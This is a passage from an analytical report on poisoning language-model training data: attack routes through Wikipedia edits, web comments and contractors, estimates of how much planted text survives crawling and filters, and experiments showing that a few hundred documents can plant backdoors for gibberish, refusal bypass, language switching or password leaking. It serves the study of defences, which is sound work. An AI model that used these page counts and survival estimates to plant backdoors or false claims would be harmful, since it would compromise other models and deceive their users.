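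The researchers did not edit Wikipedia themselves because they considered doing so unethical. Their estimate is therefore based on how quickly volunteers removed other people's edits, most of which were probably not attempts at poisoning. Volunteers might take longer to notice a plausible false claim than an obscenity.

Wikipedia is also a small part of the data. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Its influence may be greater than its share of documents, because some developers train a model on the same Wikipedia articles several times.

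Someone who follows Wikipedia's rules doesn't need to time their edits to a particular snapshot of the site. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examines how edits by a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians influenced language models. The edits were factual and survived Wikipedia's usual review, so they could appear in every later snapshot. The researchers are affiliated with animal welfare organisations, so they have a stake in the result. Still, a company or government could use the same route to add accurate but one-sided material.

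### What dataset maintainers have changed

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image so that developers can discard any download that doesn't match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish these hashes. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

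The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A website that resizes a picture or saves it in another format changes its hash, so a developer who required a match would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Looser fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers know how to defeat them.

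Reviewers of the paper complained that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that practically every large dataset from the previous decade lacked this protection, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first released the paper. The reviewers had a point, since the attack revealed no new weakness in computer security, but that doesn't reduce the risk to developers.

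LAION (2024) has since announced a revised version of its largest dataset, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that it lists a hash with each address. LAION revised the dataset to remove links to suspected images of child abuse, so any protection against poisoning is a side effect. Developers still have to choose to check the hashes. The downloading program appears to have changed little. In April 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed August 2024 as the date of the program's last code update.

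Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles into each snapshot in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. If Wikimedia spread the copying over 24 hours and volunteers took 2.5 hours to catch a bad edit, about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Volunteers catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut surviving bad edits by a factor of five.

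Wikimedia has rebuilt its snapshot system, but apparently for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Its engineers record their work on a public site called Phabricator. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a process that writes snapshots from a stored table of every page's history. Three changes affect an attacker:

- Wikimedia now publishes SHA-256 hashes with the new files, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records. These can't catch a false edit that was already in the article.
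- In January 2026 Wikimedia stopped producing its mid-month snapshot, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). That halves the number of opportunities. The date is still predictable, because Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* puts the full snapshot on the 1st of the month.
- The new process may not copy articles one at a time, in which case the old timing formula wouldn't apply to it. A single cut-off for every article could be easier to predict. Wikimedia also still uses the old process to produce its standard file of current articles.

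The 6.5% estimate therefore describes a system that Wikimedia has partly replaced, and the chance of success today could be higher or lower.

Companies that pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikimedia's commercial service, can get closer to the delay that Carlini and colleagues wanted. Each article comes with information about its latest editor and a score for how likely volunteers are to reverse the latest edit. A developer could skip suspicious edits or wait a day to see whether they last. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia positions itself as a defence against AI slop* (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among Wikimedia's partners.

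The scores would be hard to use as a filter. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, the software gives a 72% chance that somebody will reverse an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The editor had made more than 1,600 edits and was trying to simplify a table. A filter strict enough to reject that edit would probably reject many other honest ones.

None of these measures protects the rest of the web. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no volunteers who review changes. They suggest that developers could trust a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. That may not be difficult. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers about 1.5 million domains that security software flagged between January and May 2026, and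 reports many cases in which somebody registered thousands of domains through one company in a single day.

### Other ways into the training data

Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who has only an ordinary web user's access and adds text to other people's websites, for example in public comments. Training pipelines also take in data from sources that are harder for the public to reach.

**Public hubs.** Anyone with an account can upload a dataset or a model to a site such as Hugging Face, but an attacker then has to hope that a developer chooses it. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tests something similar, which is whether a finished AI system will rely on a planted dataset when it looks for evidence. The researchers altered real datasets on five topics to reverse or exaggerate a finding that the originals supported, then put the altered versions on open data platforms for AI systems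 to find. A developer who chooses data for training may be more careful, or may never look at those platforms.

An uploaded model is a threat if a developer builds on it or uses it to generate training data. Frontier developers have strong models of their own, so they probably need a stranger's model less than a small company does.

Almost anyone can become a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic and submit poisoned data in conversations. But they have little control over whether that data is used for training, because customers can't tell which conversations the company will select.

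Contractors work more directly on the model than any website owner does. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites laboratory tests of backdoors in both fine-tuning and preference training. It also reports new fine-tuning tests on Llama 3.1 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers accessed through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The researchers supplied the poisoned data themselves, so the tests show what such data can do once it is in the training set, but not whether a dishonest contractor could get it past a company's checks.

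Contractors also take a bigger personal risk than someone who posts a false web page, who can remain anonymous. Contractors usually have to give a name and bank details, and the company can trace an answer back to whoever wrote it.

An attacker can poison model-written training text indirectly, through either the model that writes it or the web pages that the model rewrites. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned pages, the rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. For example, if a kettle maker published false stories about fires caused by a rival's kettles, a model might reword the stories but keep the accusation. The test doesn't show whether a backdoor in an older model would pass to a newer one trained on its text.

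**Insiders.** An employee who can change the data after filtering could avoid every obstacle that a poisoned web page faces. Carlini and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that everyone who maintains or downloads a dataset is honest. But engineers in Los Angeles jammed traffic signals during a labour dispute, and there is no obvious reason why AI companies would be immune to similar sabotage.

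Some insiders work outside the AI company. The maintainer of a popular public dataset could add bad data that many developers would download. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of each dataset's contents, which would make it harder for a dishonest maintainer to give different users different versions.

### How much access tells an assessor

An assessor who used the car industry's points for access, from 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult), might score the ways into a training pipeline like this:

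| Way in | Who can use it | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new or expired domain | Anyone with a few dollars | Real purchases; training on simulated swaps | 0 |
| Wikipedia | Anyone with a browser, for most pages | Estimate from records of past edits | 0 or 1 |
| A public hub | Anyone with an account | Test of AI systems that search for data, but not of training | 0 or 1 |
| Conversations with a product | Almost any customer | Companies' statements that they train on some of them | 1 |
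| Text that a model rewrites | Anyone who can publish the original | Laboratory test of rewriting | 0 or 1 |
| Contract work | People whom a data company hires | Laboratory tests with data that researchers inserted | 4 |
| A job with access to the data | A small number of staff | Assumption, with a comparable case in transport | 10 |

The points are rough, and another assessor might give contract work 10, but there would still be a gap between routes open to the public and routes that require a job.

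Among outsiders, though, the scores barely differ. A student with $60, a kettle maker and a foreign intelligence service all get 0 for publishing a web page. The intelligence service can afford more pages and better writers, but that doesn't give it better access to any one page. It would have a clearer advantage in placing someone inside a company, where access is still scarce.

This limits how an assessor can use Wang and colleagues' ratings. An assessor can reasonably rate poisoning from inside a company as unlikely because few people have the access. That reason doesn't apply to the open web, so a low likelihood rating there would need another basis, such as attackers lacking a motive, or a crawler and filters that reject most of what an attacker publishes.

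## What is the chance that planted text reaches the training set?

Planted text reaches a model only if a crawler saves the page, the developer's software extracts the planted words as part of the page's text, and the filters keep them. Graf and colleagues' HalfLife analysis estimates how much gets through, and is the closest thing to a measured likelihood for web poisoning.

The attacker leaves comments on other people's websites. For example, a kettle maker could claim, in comments under hundreds of product reviews, that a rival's kettle caught fire.

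### Following a comment through the pipeline

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(extracted) × P(kept)

| Factor | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| P(injectable) | A randomly chosen page carries comments, so an outsider could probably add one | 3.4% |
| P(extracted) | The comment is still there after software turns the page code into plain text | 71.9% |
| P(kept) | The filters keep the text that contains the comment | 5.5% |

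For the first factor, Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and found comments on about 6,200 of them.

The second factor depends on the extractor, a program that tries to keep a page's main text and discard menus, footers and other clutter. Comments fall between main text and clutter, and the extractor kept most of them.

The estimate of the third factor uses the public filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Three successive stages kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, so the factor is about 0.055 (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471).

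The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, so a comment aimed at a random web page has roughly a one in 750 chance of reaching the training set. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The totals that Ettinger and colleagues report for the full Olmo 3 dataset provide a rough check on the third factor. Their rules and language filter kept 15.4% of the original documents, and their final mix used 32.6% of the web documents left after they removed duplicates. Multiplying these percentages, which ignores the removal of duplicates, gives 5.0%, close to the 5.5% in HalfLife. The small sample therefore seems fairly typical of the whole pipeline, though both figures come from much the same filters.

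These filters evaluate each document as a whole. A comment is usually a few lines at the end of a longer article, so whether it survives probably depends more on the article than on its own wording. This would explain why survival did not increase significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived.

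### The attacker chooses the pages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor. To get an expected 250 documents into the training set, an attacker who picked pages at random would need

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 190,000 pages.

But an attacker can see which pages have comments and target only those instead of picking pages at random, so the first factor no longer applies. The chance for each page rises to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 3.9%, and the attacker needs only about 6,300 pages.

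The December 2025 crawl archive contains 2.16 billion pages (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). If 3.4% of them carry comments, the attacker has about 73 million suitable pages to choose from and needs only one in every 12,000.

An attacker who knew which pages the filters would keep could also drop the third factor and would need about 350 pages. That is unrealistic against a company that keeps its filters private, but less so against an open project that publishes its data and tools, although Graf and colleagues leave open how much these would help an attacker.

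The result for the same pipeline is thus 190,000, 6,300 or 350, depending on how well the attacker chooses, which makes it hard to rate as low, medium or high. The rating also depends on whether the assessor takes "the attack" to mean one comment or a campaign of thousands. A 0.13% chance sounds low for one comment, but if each comment on a suitable page has an independent 3.9% chance, 18 comments give a slightly better than even chance that at least one gets in, and 100 comments raise that to 98%.

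These figures cover only part of what Wang and colleagues mean by likelihood. They leave out how often anyone tries to plant text, and whether the model learns what the attacker wants from the text that gets in.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Online advertising looks like an even easier way to plant text. Anyone with a credit card can buy space through an advertising network, which places the advertisement on many websites without asking each owner. An assessor who scored only access would rate advertisements about the same as comments.

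In HalfLife, Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Websites usually store comments as part of the page, but a visitor's browser fetches advertisements from another company's computers after the page opens. Common Crawl saves the page without running the code that fetches the advertisements, so it misses them.

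Some crawlers do run that code, so the researchers visited 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most slots now filled, but about three-quarters held a frame from another website, and the frame's contents did not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was all topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code rather than text written by advertisers.

The result covers only advertisements that a network places automatically. A kettle maker could still pay a website to publish a sponsored article, which would appear in the page like any other text. But each website's owner would have to agree, which makes thousands of placements much harder to arrange.

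For developers who have a model rewrite web pages before training, the rewriting adds another factor. Graf and colleagues' rewriting test used poisoned documents that had already passed the filters, so its survival rates can be multiplied with the others:

| What the attacker planted | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A false claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
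| The trigger for a backdoor that switches off refusals | 6.7% |
| Random characters, meant to make the model produce gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated text, meant to make the model reveal its instructions | 1.0% |

If a developer rewrote everything this way, an attacker would need about 9,700 pages instead of 6,300 to plant a false claim, and about 95,000 to plant the backdoor. The harmful answers in the backdoor documents survived rewriting 70% of the time, but without the trigger they can't teach the model to give such answers only when the trigger appears. These figures come from one model and one set of instructions, and a different model or different instructions might preserve more or less of the planted text.

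A developer could give advertisements little attention and expect rewriting to protect better against backdoors than against false claims. HalfLife is more reliable for such comparisons than for estimating exactly how many pages an attacker needs.

### Steps that the estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues tested three automated methods of posting comments on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comment systems. They avoided real websites because posting there could have harmed the sites or their users. All three methods worked, but the copies used default settings that allow anonymous comments, and real sites may have spam filters or moderators that don't show up in a saved page.

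The researchers also found 372,883 pages with comment systems in a larger sample from the same crawl, and 84,429 of them appeared to let people post without an account. Vaughan and Nagel's figures imply that the sample held about 2.16 million pages, so roughly 3.9% of them appeared to allow this. This is close to the 3.4% in the formula, but it still measures how many pages appear to accept comments, not how many would publish them. If spam filters and moderators stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would need 63,000 pages instead of 6,300.

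HalfLife also starts with pages that Common Crawl has already saved. A real attacker adds a comment to a page and needs a crawler to come back while the comment is still there. Return visits are common, since about 64% of the addresses in the December 2025 release had appeared in an earlier crawl. But that figure doesn't give the chance that a crawler will revisit a particular page within, say, six months. If that chance were one half, the number of pages an attacker needs would double again. Frontier companies' own crawlers may visit different pages on a different schedule.

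Deduplication, the removal of copies, could help or hurt the attacker. It had no effect in Graf and colleagues' sample, probably because a small sample contains few copies of the same page. In the full Olmo 3 pipeline, it removed 75% of the web documents. Many of these were repeated crawls of the same page, and when versions were nearly identical, Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent. A comment that is still online at the last crawl therefore survives this step, but one that a moderator has deleted by then is removed with the older version. The pipeline also removes repeated copies of long passages, so an attacker who pasted the same long comment on thousands of pages might end up with only a few copies in the dataset.

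### Other developers' filters

HalfLife uses one open pipeline to represent all the private ones. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pipelines behind three other public datasets and ran the same 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through each. The last column below combines their results with HalfLife's 71.9% for extraction. The comparison is rough because the pipelines use different extractors and pages with comments may not be typical.

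| Pipeline | Share of pages kept | Pages with comments needed for an expected 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% | 2,300 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 4,000 |
| Olmo 3, as used in HalfLife | 5.5% | 6,300 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 170,000 |

The DCLM figure is very uncertain because it is based on about four surviving pages. Even without it, the number of pages varies almost threefold between pipelines.

Many pages were rejected because of their language, as only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. FineWeb kept 33.2% of the pages that passed the language check. An attacker who chose only English pages would therefore need about 1,000 pages instead of 4,000 to reach the FineWeb dataset.

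The chance also depends on which extractor the developer uses. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the same web pages through three popular extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. An attacker who tested a comment against one extractor could easily misjudge whether it would reach the training set of a developer who uses another.

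A single setting might remove most comments. *HTML2Text*, the manual page for Resiliparse, the extractor in the Olmo 3 pipeline, lists an option to include or exclude comment sections as main content. Trafilatura, the extractor behind FineWeb, also has an option to leave comments out. A developer who excluded comments could push the 71.9% towards zero, but would also lose honest discussions.

Developers also have a reason to use several extractors at once. Li and colleagues found that combining the output of all three yielded up to 71% more training text with no loss of performance on standard tests. A developer short of data might well do this, and a planted comment would then need to survive only one of the three extractors.

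One small test has checked this kind of estimate against a finished dataset. Zhang and colleagues studied Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. Their copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had saved. One crawl contained 34 such pages, so about one should have reached the part of FineWeb made from that crawl, and they found one there.

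The match is encouraging, but one page is very little evidence. A true survival rate of 0.5% would still give a 16% chance of finding at least one page, and a rate of 10% would give a 13% chance of finding at most one. The test also used whole pages on the developer's own website, so it doesn't show whether comments get posted or extracted.

### Why an expected 250 is not a certain 250

With 6,300 pages, the attacker would get 250 documents into the training set on average. Even if HalfLife's probabilities were exactly right and each comment had an independent chance, the total would usually fall between 220 and 280, and it would reach 250 only about half the time. To be 95% sure of at least 250, the attacker would need about 7,000 pages.

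But comments from one attacker are unlikely to be independent. They will probably share a subject, style and layout, so a rule that removes one may remove them all. When Zhang and colleagues changed one formatting feature on a batch of generated pages, the share that survived the FineWeb pipeline fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. In another of their tests, which used text from a service that deliberately feeds false information to AI crawlers, a single rule accounted for 97.2% of the removals.

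Suppose there is a 50% chance that some rule in the developer's pipeline removes all of the attacker's comments, and that otherwise 500 get through. The average is still 250, but the attacker gets either nothing or twice what they wanted. The table compares this case with independent comments and with a stricter pipeline.

| How the comments fare | Typical result from 6,300 pages | Chance of at least 250 documents | Chance with twice as many pages |
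|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent chance | 220 to 280 | About 50% | Almost 100% |
| One rule removes them all half the time | 0 or about 500 | 50% | 50% |
| One rule removes them all nine times in ten | 0 or about 2,500 | 10% | 10% |

All three cases have the same expected number of documents, and HalfLife reports only averages, so its results can't distinguish between them. Yet they call for different responses. If each comment survives independently, an attacker can make up for a low survival rate by posting more, and a filter that removes half of the comments only doubles the number the attacker has to post. If one rule accepts or rejects the whole batch, posting more of the same doesn't help, and the attacker has to vary the comments or try to learn the rule. The developer can't tell from an average survival rate of 4% whether its filters would let through a few comments from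 every campaign or every comment from a few campaigns.

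## How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

An attacker has to get enough poisoned text past the filters for the attack to work. Wang and colleagues count the amount of data an attacker can change as part of the attacker's capability, so an assessor needs to know how much an attack requires.

An attack might need to poison a fixed share of the training data, or only a fixed number of documents. If it needs a share, a developer can protect a model by training it on more clean text, which dilutes the poison. More clean text wouldn't help if a fixed number is enough, just as adding names to a phone book doesn't correct a wrong number already in it.

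### The older assumption of a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, treated poison like salt. They let the attacker write 0.1% of the tokens in the training data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) and tested four attacks separately:

- A trigger makes the model produce gibberish.
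- A trigger makes the model repeat the text it was given, which could expose private instructions.
- A trigger makes the model answer harmful requests.
- The model prefers one product to another, or believes a false fact, with no trigger at all.

The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot, and three of the four attacks still worked. The gibberish attack was the strongest, and in some models it worked on every prompt that contained the trigger. The fourth attack, on harmful requests, failed. Its trigger often made the model incoherent but did not make it measurably less safe.

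The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the training data poisoned as with 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for an early Olmo model, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives almost 0.3%, but the attacker would have to edit every article to reach that share.

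The experiment also couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. Separating the two effects required changing the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed.

### Seventy-two models

A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

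The team reused the gibberish attack because they could measure it without first turning the model into a chatbot. Each poisoned document started with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random points in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. That made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each.

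To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high when each word is hard to predict from the words before it, as in gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200. With 500, the results were very similar across the four sizes. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text for a model of the same size also made little difference.

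The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of three training sets those tokens would make up, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the 0.1% share used in the earlier experiments.

| Training tokens | Example | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | Smallest model in the test | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
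| 260 billion | Largest model in the test | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion | A frontier-sized training set, not tested | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

The attacker would write the same 250 documents in every row, but an assessor who rated capability by the poisoned share of the training data would conclude that the attack gets 1,250 times harder from the first row to the last.

The choice also affects whether some attacks look possible. HalfLife estimates that an attacker would have to comment on about 6,300 pages if the attack needed 250 documents, but about 226 million pages if it needed 8.9 million. Common Crawl's December 2025 release appears to contain only a third that many pages with comments.

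### What the number 250 means

The team tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, and 250 was the smallest that worked. The true minimum for this attack is between 100 and 250, and it may vary a little with model size. Graphs in Anthropic's account of the study show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed between 150 and 250.

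The earlier experiments fit this range. The million poisoned tokens that worked for Zhang and colleagues are more than the 420,000 in 250 documents. The next smaller amount they tested, 100,000 tokens, is less than the 168,000 in the 100 documents that failed. The comparison is loose because the two teams wrote different kinds of documents.

Documents may also be the wrong unit to count. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues used to estimate survival averaged fewer than 38 words. If success depends on the total amount of poisoned text, an attacker would need thousands of such comments in the training set instead of 250. If it depends on how many separate times the trigger appears in training, short comments might work just as well.

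Some evidence suggests that the number of separate encounters with poison matters. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of examples, and the team found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. They suspect that the model has to adjust its weights in response to poison a certain number of times. But they did not vary document length, so the page counts from HalfLife could be much too low for an attacker who can only leave short comments.

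Anthropic argues that the result does little to help attackers, because someone who could guarantee that one page reached the training data could also make the page longer. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who owns a website, but weaker for one who comments on other people's websites, where a very long comment would stand out and no single comment is sure to reach the training data.

### Other behaviours need different numbers

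Gibberish is easy to plant and fairly harmless, so the same team tested whether the pattern held for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of their share of the data.

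In another test, researchers gave 10 entirely poisoned batches to copies of Pythia from early, halfway and late in its training. Each copy learned the backdoor after about four batches, no matter how much clean text it had already been trained on. That is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, but filling whole batches with poison is an inefficient way to plant a backdoor.

The team found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This formula fits the results:

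attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example makes 0.86^β smaller, which brings the power of n closer to 1 and the success rate closer to its maximum. The size of the training set has very little effect. According to the formula, if the training set grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate.

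The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger training sets. The result doesn't depend on the formula, however. When they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share needed therefore fell from 5–9% of the smallest set to less than 0.1% of the largest.

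The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on the training settings. It rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value.

A separate group has since found the same pattern with a more harmful behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to leak its user's passwords and keys once the date reached a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, and it became common from about 1,000.

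In some of the failed runs, poison made up almost half of the training data, so a large share did not help an attacker who had too few examples. But the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest, so this experiment covers a narrower range of dilution than the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Near the threshold, four training runs on identical data had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. An attacker who can't repeat the training would therefore want to use comfortably more poisoned documents than the minimum.

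These results support measuring attacks by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but they don't support one number for every attack. If a harmful backdoor in web text needed 1,000 documents instead of 250, the attacker would have to comment on about 25,000 pages instead of 6,300. That is still far fewer than the millions of pages needed if the attack required a fixed share of the data.

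### Clean data can help the attacker

The studies so far suggest that clean data does little to protect a model from a backdoor and in some cases makes the backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that all mentioned a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. The researchers trained a second copy of the original model on these lists, and it still answered everything in English.

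They then added 100,000 ordinary lists of numbers, written for people with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned the chosen name, and never otherwise. Training longer on poisoned lists alone, even with 20 times as many, led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain that the model can't tell from the poisoned lists alone whether German goes with the name or the number task, because the two always appear together. It tends to connect German with the task, which is more prominent but doesn't occur in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

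They express the idea in a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is how much of the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500, which gives these results:

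| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Predicted strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% |
| 100,000 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated task | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000, same task | 6% |

The last row shows that an attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned lists. In the experiments, the model needed about 500, even with 100,000 clean lists. The formula also doesn't explain why a different model did learn the German backdoor from poison alone once it had at least 50,000 poisoned lists.

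Unrelated clean data did weaken the effect. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model stopped answering in German. The effect also shrank when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

Poisoned documents in web data would usually be much rarer than that. With batches the size of Pythia's, 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens would be about one in every 500 batches. The gibberish attack worked at roughly this dilution. But Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mostly on two small language models, so it is uncertain whether clean web text would strengthen a backdoor in the same way.

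Clean data also helps an attacker keep a backdoor hidden, because a model that leaks passwords only when triggered is harder to catch than one that leaks them at random. When Pallakonda and colleagues used at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

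A developer might check a contractor's data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that this test could miss a backdoor that appears only when the developer mixes the contractor's data with its own. A safer test would include clean examples of the same task.

### Later training can remove the effect

Most of the pretraining tests measured the base model, but the public uses the post-trained model. The study of 72 models did not show that 250 documents could affect a finished assistant. When the researchers continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. The same treatment, with about 100 examples, cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

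That fine-tuning targeted the exact behaviour the team had planted. A developer who didn't know what the backdoor did would have to hope that normal safety training covered it. Zhang and colleagues found that normal training removed the backdoor for harmful requests but not the one that produced gibberish. This may be because safety training includes many harmful requests but does little to stop a model from producing gibberish after a strange string of characters.

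Planted opinions may fade as well. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that favoured one company over a rival. The three pairs of rivals were carmakers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to answers that favoured the company the attacker chose. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

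| Model and stage | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, base model | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million, after fine-tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion, base model | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion, after fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning, while the largest kept less than 15%. If this trend continued in larger models, a kettle maker that planted false claims about a rival would have little influence on a frontier assistant.

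It may not continue. At the same 0.1% poison rate, Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences did survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different training data and fine-tuning, and neither tested anything close to a frontier model.

Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, so their larger models also trained on more poison. The model with 65 million parameters at 0.01% and the one with 709 million at 0.001% trained on similar amounts, about 260,000 and 284,000 poisoned tokens. Before fine-tuning, their preferences had shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, even though the smaller model's share of poison was ten times larger.

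Some pairs match less closely. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2. The amount of poison seems to explain much of the effect on opinions, but its share of the training data or the size of the model probably matters too.

### General damage follows the share

An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted. They measured how much worse the poisoned model was at predicting clean text:

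Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If Δ is 0.1, the poisoned model's perplexity is 10% higher. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows as the poison rate rises. Doubling the poison rate would double the damage if a were 1 and quadruple it if a were 2.

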